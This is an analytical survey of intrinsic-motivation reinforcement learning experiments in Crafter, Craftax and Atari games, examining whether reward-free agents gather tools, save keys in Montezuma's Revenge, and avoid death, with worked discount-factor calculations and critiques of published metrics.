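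DreamerV2, trained on Crafter's reward, made a wooden pickaxe 18 times as often as Plan2Explore and collected stone 85 times as often, with the same kind of world model and the same number of steps. The small budget therefore doesn't explain the earlier gaps. A million steps were enough to learn these actions, but the reward for information gain rarely led Plan2Explore to carry them out. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* likewise found that an agent with a reward tailored to the game beat the intrinsically rewarded agents on most measures of exploration. Task reward doesn't always help this much. Rainbow, which Hafner also trained on Crafter's reward, collected stone in 0.2% of episodes, less often than either reward-free agent.

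### Totals, scores and episode length

The sum of an agent's 22 success rates is the average number of achievements it unlocks per episode. The random agent averages the most, 2.28, followed by Plan2Explore with 2.08 and RND with 1.90. This order depends on one achievement, waking up from sleep, which the random agent unlocked in nearly every episode and RND in very few. Without it, RND averages 1.82, Plan2Explore 1.60 and the random agent 1.34.

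The official score averages the logarithms of the success rates. For RND, the 22 values of $\log(1+s_i)$, with each rate $s_i$ in percent, add up to about 24.3, which gives

$$S = \exp\Big(\frac{24.3}{22}\Big)-1 \approx 2.0$$

This matches the published score, although a calculation from the average rates is only approximate because Hafner calculated a score for each seed and then averaged the scores.

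Very different agents can get similar scores. An agent that unlocked each of the 22 achievements in 2% of its episodes would score 2.0, while one that unlocked the same five in every episode and no others would score 1.85. In the sum of logarithms used to calculate RND's score, collecting stone in 0.6% of episodes instead of none adds 0.47, while raising the wood rate from 24.4% to 49.6% adds 0.69.

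Waking up also affects the score. Averaged over the other 21 achievements, RND scores about 1.9, Plan2Explore 1.7 and the random agent 1.1. Plan2Explore's slight lead over RND in the official score therefore comes entirely from waking up more often. Both agents lead the random agent by more when waking up is excluded.

Hafner prefers this kind of average for reward-free agents partly because they may stop pursuing an achievement after a few successes. It is hard to tell from the published numbers whether this happened. In the last 100,000 steps of training, RND would have earned an average of 0.7 per episode under Crafter's reward, compared with 2.1 for both Plan2Explore and the random agent. That reward also counts waking up and subtracts points for lost health, so the low figure doesn't show that RND had stopped gathering wood.

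The rates are also per episode, so an agent that survives longer has more time to find things. Suppose the random agent lived two and a half times as long without changing its behaviour. If its chances in each stretch of time were independent, its wood rate would rise from 24.4% to about 50%, close to RND's. Its table and pickaxe rates would rise more steeply, because it would keep the wood it had already collected. But its sapling rate would rise to over 80%, compared with RND's 34.1%. So RND's agent was not just acting at random for longer. Hafner reports no episode lengths, so longer survival could still account for part of RND's lead in wood and tables.

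Episode length also determines how many events the smallest rates represent. If episodes lasted 200 steps, for example, one run would contain 5,000 episodes, and a rate of 0.1% would correspond to five episodes.

Hafner twice describes the reward-free agents more favourably than the rates support, saying that they occasionally make stone swords and that Plan2Explore defeats monsters more often "to ensure longer survival". Both agents have a rate of 0.0% for stone swords, which after rounding means fewer than one episode in 2,000. Plan2Explore defeats zombies in 0.2% of episodes, compared with 0.1% for random actions, and skeletons in 0.2%, compared with 0.0%. These differences are tiny, and Plan2Explore's reward has no term for survival.

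### A reward for unpredictable futures

Mohamed and colleagues ran their agents for a billion steps in Craftax-Classic, a fast reimplementation of Crafter. That is a thousand times as many steps as Hafner used. The agents received 1,345 numbers instead of an image. These described the visible terrain and creatures, the inventory and the player's condition.

*Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) reports that PPO-RNN, a version of PPO with memory, reliably unlocked all but two achievements in Craftax-Classic when trained with task reward for a billion steps. It collected diamonds somewhat less reliably and ate plants only very rarely. A billion steps are therefore enough to learn to make stone and iron tools, at least when the agent is rewarded for making them.

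The method that Mohamed and colleagues propose, C-TeC, uses two networks. One turns the current state and action into a list of numbers, $\phi(s,a)$, and the other does the same for a later state, $\psi(s_f)$. Training moves the two lists closer together if the later state followed that state and action in recorded play, and further apart if it came from elsewhere. The reward is the distance between them:

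$$r = \|\phi(s,a)-\psi(s_f)\|$$

If the networks learned the probabilities perfectly, the average reward would be

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = H[S_f\mid s,a] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(s_f)\big]$$

The first term is large when many different states could follow, and the second is larger when those states are already common in the agent's stored experience. Suppose four states each make up a quarter of that experience. An action that always leads to the same one earns $-\log 4$, or about −1.39. An action that leads to each of the four equally often earns 0, the highest possible value. An action that always leads to a state making up 1% of experience earns about −4.6.

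If its networks were perfect, C-TeC would give an agent little reason to make a tool it had rarely made before, provided that the action always works. The incentive has to come from the networks' errors. Until they learn that an action beside a table produces a pickaxe, their outputs stay far apart and the reward is high. Mohamed and colleagues found that these learned representations are essential, since the agent explored poorly when they replaced the two networks with a single one that took in the state, the action and the later state together.

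C-TeC's reward also has a very short horizon in Craftax-Classic. Mohamed and colleagues set the discount factor, which gives later states less weight, to 0.3 for this game, so the first three states get about 97% of the weight. In their robot experiments, they found that 0.99 generally worked well. The agent still adds up its rewards over a long period, but each reward reflects how unpredictable the next step or two is, and doesn't directly measure what a pickaxe will make possible hundreds of steps later. C-TeC is therefore fairly close to prediction-error curiosity in this game.

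Mohamed and colleagues compared C-TeC with random actions, RND, ICM and E3B, a method that rewards an agent for reaching states unlike those it has already visited in the same episode. C-TeC had the highest sum of success rates across achievements. In Hafner's benchmark, the random agent came first on this measure because of its success at waking up. Mohamed and colleagues show some achievements C-TeC unlocked in one evaluation episode but don't give individual success rates, so its lead could come from better tools, from drinking and sleeping, or from both.

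Mohamed and colleagues also compared C-TeC with ETD, the method from *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (2025), in Crafter, again without task reward. ETD learns to estimate how many steps separate two states, and rewards the agent for reaching states far from all those it has visited in the episode. C-TeC did significantly better. However, they tried several configurations of C-TeC and kept the best, but ran ETD with its published settings.

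Their tentative explanation is that ETD depends on where the agent has been, while C-TeC favours states that lead to many others. They illustrate this with a small tree-shaped world in which moving down from the first junction usually fails. The C-TeC agent learned to stay at the junction, from which it could reach several different states, while the ETD agent kept heading for the deepest state. The C-TeC agent's behaviour resembles a preference for keeping options open, but its discount factor was 0.9, so it looked much further ahead than the agent in Craftax-Classic. It also stayed at the junction instead of using its options, which in a crafting game might mean standing beside a table with wood and not making a tool.

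### Exploring to train a world model

Keller and colleagues tested 24 intrinsic rewards in Craftax-Classic, using each to drive an explorer for 5 million steps with images as observations. The scores come from a second policy, which was trained inside the resulting world model on imagined sequences of 15 steps. A separate network, trained on the explorer's experience, predicted the task reward for this policy, but the task reward never influenced the explorer.

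With the best intrinsic reward, an agent scored 51% as high as one trained on the task reward. Many of the same methods reached 100% on robot-control tasks when the agent observed the robot's joints directly. In Craftax-Classic, a simple prediction-error reward did well, while many of the entropy and competency rewards did no better than random actions.

These scores are indirect evidence about gathering. The reward predictor can learn that a stone pickaxe earns reward only if an explorer has made one, so a high score implies that the explorer reached a reasonable range of achievements, though not necessarily often. An explorer that makes a pickaxe in one episode out of 40 might provide enough examples for the second policy to make one almost every time. A low score doesn't prove that the explorer gathered little, because the world model may have failed to learn from the explorer's experience.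 Keller and colleagues found that the scores also depended on how the world model represented images. Curiosity and entropy rewards did best with a model that learned to reconstruct each image, whereas competency rewards did better with models that didn't.

Entropy rewards produced weak results in this study, despite the argument that covering many states leads an agent to acquire tools. In the two-room example, an agent that maximised entropy perfectly would hold the tool 91% of the time. But the four entropy methods in this study estimate novelty from the world model's internal features, which may hardly differ between a state with a pickaxe and one without. Their results show that a practical estimate of the objective can work much worse than the ideal objective.

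The competency group consists of 11 rewards, four of them based on empowerment. Keller and colleagues suspect that rewards for control over outcomes work poorly with images because computing them requires estimating how much information actions or skills carry about very complex observations. Their empowerment rewards were also one-step approximations, and most of a tool's benefits take longer than one step to appear. Without these limitations, one might expect rewards for control over outcomes to favour tools most directly.

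Keller and colleagues then gave the agents 500,000 steps of practice on the actual task. Each kept its world model and stored experience but started with a new policy. The agent that had explored with Never Give Up, a method that multiplies RND's bonus by a second bonus for states unlike other recent ones, did best. It scored 15.8 per episode, compared with 5.9 for an agent that had started from scratch. An agent that hadn't explored needed about 3.1 million steps to do as well, not counting the 5 million steps the other agent spent exploring.

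Training the second policy inside the world model for 500,000 updates instead of 50,000 did not raise its initial score, and the policy then improved much less during practice in the real game. Keller and colleagues suggest that the model may represent familiar states accurately but the steps needed for further progress poorly. That would be consistent with explorers rarely getting past the early part of the tool chain, but the study doesn't measure how often they made each tool.

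C-TeC did not stand out among the 24. Averaged over Craftax-Classic and several robot-walking tests, it raised performance after practice by 0.8% of the task-trained agent's score, compared with 17.7% for simple prediction error. Keller and colleagues used a version with a discount factor of 0.99, which looks much further ahead than the original did in this game. The result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier ranking, but it suggests that C-TeC's advantage depends on how researchers set it up and what they measure.

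### Adding a bonus to the game's own reward

Matthews and colleagues tested whether novelty bonuses help agents that already receive task reward. They used the full version of Craftax, which extends Crafter to nine floors and 65 achievements, and added bonuses from RND, ICM and E3B to the task reward. They trained each agent for a billion steps with ten seeds. None of the bonuses improved the total reward, and E3B significantly lowered it. Every agent learned to make a wooden pickaxe reliably, with or without a bonus.

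Matthews and colleagues suggest that the game already gives reward often enough for an agent to learn from, so a bonus may only distract it. This explanation would not apply to an agent without task reward, which has only the bonus to learn from. The experiment therefore shows that a novelty bonus helped little when the task reward already rewarded making tools, but it does not show how many tools an agent would make with the bonus alone.

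A later experiment in full Craftax also suggests that RND does not sustain exploration on its own. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) compares PPO and RND with and without an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the choice of actions varied. RND performed worse without this bonus. The paper's own method, which uses neither an entropy bonus nor an intrinsic reward, was competitive with PPO and RND when they had the bonus. Mohamed and colleagues' agents also received an entropy bonus, so some of their exploration may have come from that bonus rather than from the intrinsic reward.

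There is some evidence that a bonus can help in Crafter when training is short. Ferrao, in *World Model Agents with Change-based Intrinsic Motivation*, trained DreamerV3, a successor to DreamerV2, for a million steps with and without a bonus for rare states and rare changes in the environment. A change could be the appearance of a new item in the inventory. With $N(s')$ for the number of visits to the new state and $N(c)$ for the number of times the change has occurred, the bonus is

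$$r = \frac{1}{N(s')+N(c)}$$

The agent with the bonus earned slightly more task reward than the one without it, and the gap stayed fairly steady throughout training. In a further test, the gap appeared to shrink as the agents did more of their learning inside the world model. At the highest setting the agents did not differ substantially, but Ferrao had to stop some runs early and draws no firm conclusion. Learning more from the same experience may provide some of the benefit of a bonus.

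All these comparisons rely mainly on total reward, which can hide a change in what an agent gathers. In the experiments by Matthews and colleagues, agents with the E3B bonus ate plants more often than any others, although their total reward was lower. PPO-RNN, the highest-scoring agent, never ate any. To eat a plant, an agent has to collect a sapling, plant it, protect it and come back when it is ripe.

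## Atari: scores, keys and new rooms

Crafter records what an agent has collected and made, whereas Atari experiments usually report the game score, which can rise without the agent acquiring anything. The advantage of Atari is that its games come from many designers and have little in common. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent can't get beyond the first room without picking up an item.

### Playing 48 games without the score

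In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues tested agents driven by prediction-error curiosity in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two 3D mazes. They gave the agents neither the score nor a signal that an episode had ended, and used the score only to evaluate the agents.

With inverse-dynamics features, the agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games (36 of 48). With features from a fixed random network, they did so in 70%. The paper's appendix gives slightly lower figures for most of the training period, 71% and 67%. If each comparison were a coin toss, an agent would win 36 or more of the 48 less than once in 2,000 tries, so curiosity clearly affected the scores. The choice of features mattered much less. Agents with inverse-dynamics features scored higher than those with random-network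 features in 55% of the games, which could easily be chance.

In some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that the score may have little to do with exploring, or that the agent may explore badly. In Pong, the games grew longer while the score levelled off, because the agent was prolonging rallies instead of winning points.

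Even a rising score is a weak measure of acquisition. The agent earns points in Breakout by hitting bricks and in Atlantis by shooting down ships. Neither game gives the player anything to carry, so a high score doesn't show whether the agent tends to gather things. The study's Super Mario Bros. result is slightly more relevant. With 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, the agent reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. It got into new areas by getting past obstacles, though, and the paper doesn't report what it picked up.

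A later experiment shows that the scores depend heavily on the set-up. In *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning*, Santana, Costa and Colombini (2023) trained agents on intrinsic reward alone in 18 Atari games. Their world model is made of small modules. Some represent the current image and others predict the next one, and the reward is the gap between prediction and outcome. The agent scored higher than their rerun of the 2018 curiosity method in 16 of the 18 games. In Atlantis it averaged 47,540 points, against 9,800 for the older method and about 10,000 for random play.

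However, Santana and colleagues ended the episode at death in all their experiments. Their reward is never negative, so this rule favours survival whether or not the agent is curious. The rule alone can't explain the lead over the older method, which they ran under the same rule, but it makes the scores hard to compare with those from the original study. They did not test Montezuma's Revenge.

An agent can also have abilities that its score doesn't reflect. In Pitfall!, a jungle game in which accidents cost points, Santana and colleagues' agent averaged −367, which is worse than the −229 that Lintunen and Machado (2026) list for random play in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*. Their own agent, Wayfarer, never achieved a positive average in Pitfall! either. But Wayfarer also learns ten options, which are behaviours that run for several steps and have their own intrinsic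 rewards. Some of the options it learned in Pitfall! are useful for reaching new places. One crossed a deadly puddle, another jumped over holes and climbed back out when it fell in, and a third travelled underground.

### Keys and doors in Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is the best Atari test of acquisition because its items let the player reach new rooms. The first level is a triangular map of 24 rooms, with four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, and opening a door uses up the key. The player can also find a sword to kill enemies, a torch to light dark rooms, and gems that are worth points.

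The player starts in a room with locked exits and one key. Lintunen and Machado estimate that reaching the key takes about 70 decisions. In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues note that a random agent leaves the room only once every few million steps. An agent that regularly reaches other rooms has therefore learned to fetch the key and use it.

Burda and colleagues trained RND agents in this game on the novelty bonus alone. The agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms. The best setting combined a non-episodic return, which continues after death, with a discount factor of 0.999. One run with this setting found 21 rooms, and in four of the five runs the best return was 6,700 points. An average human player scores 4,753, but the agents' figure is a best result, not an average.

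This is strong evidence that a reward-free agent can learn to take an item and use it to reach new places. RND has no term for keys or doors. It rewards unfamiliar images, which the rooms behind the doors provide. Picking up an object can also earn a bonus directly. Burda and colleagues plotted the bonus over an episode in which an agent passed through 17 rooms, opened two doors and collected keys, gems, a sword and an amulet, then picked up the torch for the first time. The bonus was highest when the agent interacted with the torch. Smaller peaks came from events the agent had experienced before, such as passing a difficult obstacle or narrowly escaping an enemy.

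The 6,700 points are less informative than the rooms. In the first room, the key is worth 100 points and opening a door 300, according to *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If the other keys and doors are worth the same, taking and using all four keys would earn 4 × 100 + 4 × 300 = 1,600 points, so most of the 6,700 must have come from something else, such as gems and enemies.

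The agents' returns rose during training but did not stay high. Burda and colleagues explain that the best returns came when the agents interacted with objects, and that the agents had no incentive to continue once those interactions became repetitive. This is expected with a novelty bonus that fades, because the agent loses its reason to fetch a key once both the key and the rooms behind the door are familiar. An agent with a lasting preference for keeping its options open would presumably go on collecting keys.

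The result also depends on the kind of intrinsic reward. In a separate experiment, where agents received both the score and a bonus, Burda and colleagues replaced RND with a prediction-error reward. After opening its first door, the agent went back and forth between two rooms. The game randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, so near the boundary between the rooms the agent could not reliably predict which one it would be in next. Its prediction errors never went away, and it kept collecting reward for them without needing more keys. It averaged 400 points, the value of one key and one door.

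### Entropy and the Atari scores

Zhang and colleagues tested a different approach on five Atari games that are hard to explore. Their method, MaxRenyi, maximises the Rényi entropy of the agent's state-action distribution. If $d(s,a)$ is the share of time the agent spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, this entropy is

$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)^\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, Rényi entropy becomes the ordinary entropy used earlier. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for Atari, which makes the reward $1/\sqrt{d(s,a)}$. The agent estimates $d(s,a)$ with a neural network. The reward is 10 for a state-action pair that takes up 1% of the agent's time and 100 for one that takes up 0.01%. Under ordinary entropy, the reward is $-\log d(s,a)$, which is 4.6 and 9.2 for the same pairs. MaxRenyi therefore gives the agent a much stronger incentive to seek out the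 rarest situations.

The table shows the average game scores of agents that explored for 200 million steps without receiving the score. The figures in brackets are standard deviations over five runs.

| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Venture | Gravitar | Private Eye | Solaris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0 | 0 | 173 | 25 | 1,236 |
| ICM | 1,140 (1,232) | 120 (147) | 580 (621) | 100 (0) | 1,136 (928) |
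| RND | 4,220 (736) | 740 (546) | 1,010 (886) | 6,220 (7,505) | 1,276 (712) |
| MaxRenyi | 7,540 (2,210) | 460 (273) | 1,420 (627) | 6,480 (7,813) | 1,284 (961) |

Zhang and colleagues also report higher scores, such as 8,100 for MaxRenyi in Montezuma's Revenge, but those are the scores of policies they later computed from the explorers' data using the game score.

In Montezuma's Revenge, MaxRenyi scored 79% more than RND but visited only slightly more rooms per episode. Zhang and colleagues conclude that MaxRenyi reached more of the states that earn points, perhaps because those states are hard to reach. Its higher score therefore doesn't mainly reflect opening up more of the map, and taken alone could exaggerate how much better it was at unlocking doors.

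In Private Eye, the standard deviation of the scores is larger than the mean for both MaxRenyi and RND. The figures are consistent with two of the five runs scoring around 15,000 or 16,000 and the other three around 100. Progress in this game seems to have depended on a lucky discovery early on. In Solaris, no method did clearly better than random actions.

### Recent agents and the return of the score

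Much recent work on exploration in Atari adds an intrinsic reward to the score, so it can't show what the intrinsic reward would do alone. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) reward an agent for improving its predictions instead of for making prediction errors. They report meaningful progress in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND. The intrinsic reward faded as the agent exhausted familiar areas, then jumped when it entered a new region. However, the training reward also included the game's points.

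Wayfarer is partly an exception. Its main policy learns from the score, but each option learns only from an intrinsic reward. To define these rewards, the agent learns features $u_i$ of the game image that change slowly as it plays, such as how far it has travelled along a route. One option gets

$$r = u_i(x_{t+n}) - u_i(x_t)$$

for raising feature $i$ over $n$ steps, and another gets the opposite for lowering it. An option of this kind keeps going in one direction through the game.

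In Private Eye, where the player is a detective looking for evidence, a single option learned after 6% of training to travel through streets, parks and secret passages to a gun that the player needs for the case. Lintunen and Machado estimate that getting the gun takes about 600 correct decisions in a row. The option earned reward for following the long route to the gun, not for the gun itself.

This is a good example of acquisition as a side effect of travelling far, but it doesn't separate that effect from the influence of reward. The options learn from the whole agent's experience, and the main policy, which chooses when to use them, is trained to raise the score. Points in Private Eye could therefore have helped steer the agent towards the gun. In Pitfall!, where the agent hardly ever earned points, the options are closer to reward-free behaviour.

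In *APS*, Liu and Abbeel (2021) let agents explore Atari games without the score, but they report results only after another 100,000 steps of training with it. They also built two small grid worlds in which an agent has to fetch keys to open passages, and used them to compare APT, their earlier method that maximises state entropy, with VISR, which rewards an agent for learning behaviours that are easy to tell apart. APT did worse than VISR with one key and one passage, but much better with two of each. The tests gave points for picking up a key and for reaching the goal, so they measure how well exploration prepared the agents for a task. Still, the results suggest that seeking varied states matters more when one locked passage follows another.

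### Saving keys for later

An agent that uses every key at the first opportunity can explore much of Montezuma's Revenge but can't finish the first level, because the last room is behind two doors. Lintunen and Machado work out that the player needs at least three of the four keys, must keep two of them until the third-to-last room, and must pass through at least 15 rooms in all.

Saving keys in Montezuma's Revenge is the closest thing in Atari to a test of stockpiling. Burda and colleagues found that agents trained with random network distillation (RND) rarely saved keys, and did so only by chance. Their best agents often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms but only occasionally completed the level. The researchers conclude that RND's exploration bonus works for local exploration, such as deciding whether to interact with an object, but not for decisions that an agent has to coordinate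 over a long time.

The discount factor can determine whether an agent saves a key. Suppose the agent can open a nearby door and collect 10 units of bonus 50 steps later, or save the key for a room that yields 100 units after 1,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the nearby door is worth 10 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 6, and the distant room only 0.004. With a factor of 0.999, the values are about 9.5 and 37, so saving the key is better. Burda and colleagues normally used 0.99 for the bonus when they combined it with the score, because 0.999 gave worse results in those experiments.

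A longer horizon wouldn't be enough by itself. The agent can't learn that the distant room is worth 100 units until it has been there, and it has to save two keys to get there the first time. The bonus for the nearby room fades with repeated visits, which removes one reason to waste a key on it, but the agent still gets no signal that the key would be more useful elsewhere. The game shows the agent's keys on the screen, so carrying two produces slightly different images from carrying one. Evidently this difference was too small to make agents save keys reliably.

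The agents in this analysis also received the score, which gave them a separate reason to open doors early. Burda and colleagues point out that the bonus for saving keys would have to make up for the points an agent loses by not using them. They clipped each game reward to between −1 and 1, so the 100 points for a key and the 300 for a door both counted as 1. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) warns that such clipping can change which strategy is best. Here, clipping reduced the advantage of opening a door over picking up a key, but opening a door still earned an immediate reward, so the novelty bonus alone can't explain the failure to save keys.

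Zhang and colleagues' experiments give a hint of the opposite behaviour. The researchers used the explorers' data to compute new policies for getting through a particular room. Some of these policies detoured to fetch an extra key, then came back and opened a door that was not on the shortest route. The policy either did this or failed in some other way in two of five runs with MaxRenyi's data and in all five with RND's. The policies were computed entirely from recorded experience, so the explorers must have recorded the steps that made up the detour. But the new policies were computed for a goal that the researchers had set, and they used the extra key on a door straight away.

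The reward-free RND runs don't show whether agents stockpile keys either, because their room counts cover the whole of training. An agent could find many rooms by opening different doors in different lives, even if it used each key as soon as it reached a door. To detect stockpiling, researchers would have to record how many keys the agent carried at each step and whether it passed doors it could have opened.

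## Staying alive without a reward for survival

An agent that dies in Crafter loses its tools, and one that runs out of lives in Montezuma's Revenge has to fetch the first key again. Agents that use items to reach new states might therefore avoid dying, and in several games reward-free agents do. But some training set-ups give any agent a reason to avoid death, even one that doesn't explore. Whether a set-up does this depends on whether the return stops when the agent dies or continues into its next life.

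### Returns that stop at death

Suppose an agent knows its surroundings so well that they yield an exploration bonus of only 0.05 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying there forever is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5. If rewards stop at death, dying is worth 0, so the agent should stay alive even though it has almost nothing left to discover. The same argument applies to any bonus that is never negative, including those of RND, prediction-error curiosity and APT.

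This incentive depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point for the bonus. If researchers subtracted 0.1 from every bonus, the agent would get −0.05 per step and would do best to die at once, even though the subtraction doesn't change which states are more novel. When the return continues past death, subtracting 0.1 from every reward lowers the value of every policy by 10 units, so it can't change which policy is best.

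Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode signal from their large curiosity study so that it would not give agents an incentive to survive. In Breakout, for example, the signal would have encouraged agents to keep hitting the ball, which a player has to do to stay in the game.

### Returns that continue into the next life

Now suppose the return continues, and the agent has reached a frontier where it keeps finding new things and earns 1 per step. Staying there is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the agent dies, it needs 50 steps to get back, through familiar areas that yield 0.1 per step. Restarting is therefore worth

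$$0.1\times\frac{1-0.99^{50}}{1-0.99}+0.99^{50}\times 100 \approx 3.95+60.50 = 64.45$$

Death costs the agent about 36. More generally, if the frontier yields $f$ per step, the way back yields $b$ per step and takes $k$ steps, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the cost is

$$\frac{(1-\gamma^{k})(f-b)}{1-\gamma}$$

An agent loses value by dying only because it then spends time in dull places. The loss is zero if the start is as interesting as the frontier, and it grows with the length and danger of the journey back. If the agent dies on the way in half of its attempts, just before it arrives, restarting is worth only about 49 and the agent loses 51 by dying. An agent therefore has most reason to protect a position that is hard to regain.

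With a longer horizon, the agent loses a smaller share of its future reward when it dies. With a discount factor of 0.999, the frontier is worth 1,000 and the agent loses 44 by dying, about 4% of its future reward instead of 36%. If the return stopped at death, the agent would lose all of its future reward with either discount factor.

By the same reasoning, dying is better for an agent in used-up surroundings. Staying where the bonus is 0.05 per step is worth 5, while dying and restarting from the beginning is worth about 64. Dying is also better than walking to the frontier if the walk takes more than 46 steps, assuming the agent can die immediately.

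Burda and colleagues note in the RND paper that if the return from the game score continued past death, an agent could collect points near the start, deliberately end the game, and repeat this over and over. They therefore let only the return from the novelty bonus continue into the next game. An agent could not exploit that bonus indefinitely, because it shrinks with each repetition.

Dying can also earn the agent a small bonus. In the episode of Montezuma's Revenge in which an RND agent first picked up the torch, four of the bonus peaks that Burda and colleagues labelled came when it lost a life. An agent therefore loses slightly less by dying than the example suggests.

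### Evidence from Atari

Burda and colleagues trained RND agents in Montezuma's Revenge without the score, using returns that either ended at death or continued past it. Agents whose return continued past death found more rooms. Burda and colleagues had expected this, arguing that an agent that counts everything after a game over as worth zero may become too cautious. Their example is a player who tries a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. The real penalty for failing is having to replay the opening of the game, which the player already knows.

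This suggests that a built-in incentive to survive can hinder exploration. The difference in rooms was smaller when the agents also received the score. Burda and colleagues think this is because the score helped preserve useful behaviour. They measured rooms and points in these comparisons but did not report how often the agents died.

There is also evidence that agents avoid death without such an incentive. In the large curiosity study, where returns continued past death, Burda and colleagues found that agents avoided dying because it took them back to the beginning of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, their main example, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated and harder to predict as the ball knocks bricks out. When the agent runs out of lives, the familiar full wall comes back.

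This fits the worked example, where the broken wall is the frontier and the full wall is the dull way back to it. But longer survival in Breakout doesn't show that the agent is trying to stay alive, because an agent that hits the ball only to change the bricks will also survive longer. If the agent does avoid the reset, it should guard its last life more carefully than its earlier ones, since only losing the last one restores the wall. Burda and colleagues don't report whether it did. A version of Breakout that restarted with an unfamiliar pattern of bricks would be a better test, because the agent should then have less reason to stay alive.

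Burda and colleagues also ran Pong with curious agents on both sides to find out how much of what such agents learn in Atari games depends on an opponent that follows a fixed program. The two players shared the early layers of one network, and neither received points. Their rallies grew longer during training. Eventually the games lasted so long that the emulator reached a limit, began cycling through background colours and stopped responding to the players' actions.

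Curious agents can learn to play long rallies without a fixed opponent. This is weaker evidence about survival, because a missed ball in Pong leads to a new serve rather than death. The agents may have been avoiding the familiar serve, or long rallies may have produced more prediction errors per step.

Curious agents often survive, and Liu and Abbeel tested the converse, whether rewarding survival alone would lead an agent to explore. They used Ms. Pac-Man, where the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. They compared APT, which seeks out varied states, with a variant that replaced APT's entropy reward with a simple positive reward for not dying. Both trained for 5 million steps. They measured exploration by counting the distinct states of the game's memory that each agent reached.

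The agent rewarded only for not dying reached about 1/27 as many memory states as APT. Before any training on the score, it averaged 363.7 points, barely above the 307.3 for random play, while APT averaged 687.1. These scores are averages over only three runs, but the difference in memory states is too large to dismiss easily.

An agent rewarded for staying alive doesn't necessarily explore. The experiment doesn't show whether an agent that explores will stay alive, since Liu and Abbeel don't report how long either agent survived. The survival agent may have repeated a safe routine, or it may have failed to learn how to survive. APT's own reward is never negative, so if its return stopped at death, it also had an incentive to survive.

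Some behaviour in the RND paper seems to go against self-protection. Burda and colleagues noticed that once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept playing near dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Agents in Pitfall! behaved similarly.

These agents were trained on the score as well as the novelty bonus, so this behaviour is not purely reward-free. Burda and colleagues suggest that it might occur because dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rarer in the agent's past experience than safer ones. They did not test this conjecture. If it is right, the bonus draws the agent toward situations it has seldom survived. The agent needs skill to survive there, because it can't keep jumping over the skull after a failed jump. But an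 agent with a general preference for survival would avoid the skull once it had nothing more to gain there.

### New maps in Crafter

When the agent dies in Breakout or Montezuma's Revenge, it restarts in a place it knows well. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* describes how a player who dies in Crafter restarts in a new random world with an empty inventory. The agent loses its tools but gets unexplored land. In Hafner's (2021) game code, each life begins on a patch of grass extending roughly four cells in every direction, with no zombies within ten cells. Health, food, water and rest all start at their maximum.

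Both reward-free agents in Hafner's benchmark, RND and Plan2Explore, used returns that continue past death. Suppose that after dying, such an agent earns a reward of 0.1 per step for only 10 steps before it finds new land that yields 1 per step. Death then lowers its return by about 9, compared with 36 in the earlier example. A starving agent might even gain by dying, because its next life starts with every level full.

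Acquiring tools could give an agent a reason to protect itself, because an agent with tools can lose more by dying. If a pickaxe raised the bonus from 1 to 1.5 per step, staying alive would be worth 150, and death would reduce that by about 59 unless the agent could soon make another pickaxe. But RND made a pickaxe in only one episode in 40, so it would rarely have had this reason to protect itself.

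The agent also has less to gain by restarting if the new map is too similar to earlier ones. Every map consists of the same grass, trees, water and stone, so a network that has trained on thousands of maps may make only small errors on the next one, which would then yield little bonus.

### Crafter's figures and the length of life

Hafner points out that in many earlier environments a player can survive by doing nothing. In Crafter, the player has to keep finding food and water, so a long life would be informative. The published figures that seem to bear on survival are these:

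| | Random actions | RND | Plan2Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with "wake up" (%) | 93.6 | 7.8 | 47.8 |
| Episodes with a cow eaten (%) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Return late in training | 2.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

In Hafner's code, an agent can unlock "wake up" with a short nap in daylight, so the achievement does not show that it survived the night. The player can go to sleep once its rest level has dropped by one point, which happens after 31 steps. It sleeps until the level is full again, which takes about 11 steps for one missing point, and the game then records the achievement. The random agent chooses the sleep action once every 17 steps on average, so it will almost certainly have tried to sleep by step 100. This helps explain why it seems to be the best at surviving the night. Practised human players unlocked "wake up" in only 73% of their games.

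RND's 7.8% therefore suggests that it had almost stopped choosing to sleep, possibly because the view turns dark and grey during sleep and the agent can't act, so there is little new to observe. Avoiding sleep doesn't necessarily shorten the agent's life, because a zombie takes 7 of its 9 health points if it is asleep and 2 if it is awake. An attack that wakes the agent doesn't count as waking up.

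The late-training returns don't measure lifespan either. Crafter's reward gives 1 point for each achievement and adds or subtracts 0.1 for each health point gained or lost. A player who starts with 9 health points and dies loses 0.9 in total, however long they survived. The analysis code counts the achievements in each episode and subtracts 0.9. RND's return of 0.7 therefore corresponds to 1.6 achievements per episode, and the other two agents' return of 2.1 corresponds to 3.0. The achievement for waking up could account for much of RND's shortfall.

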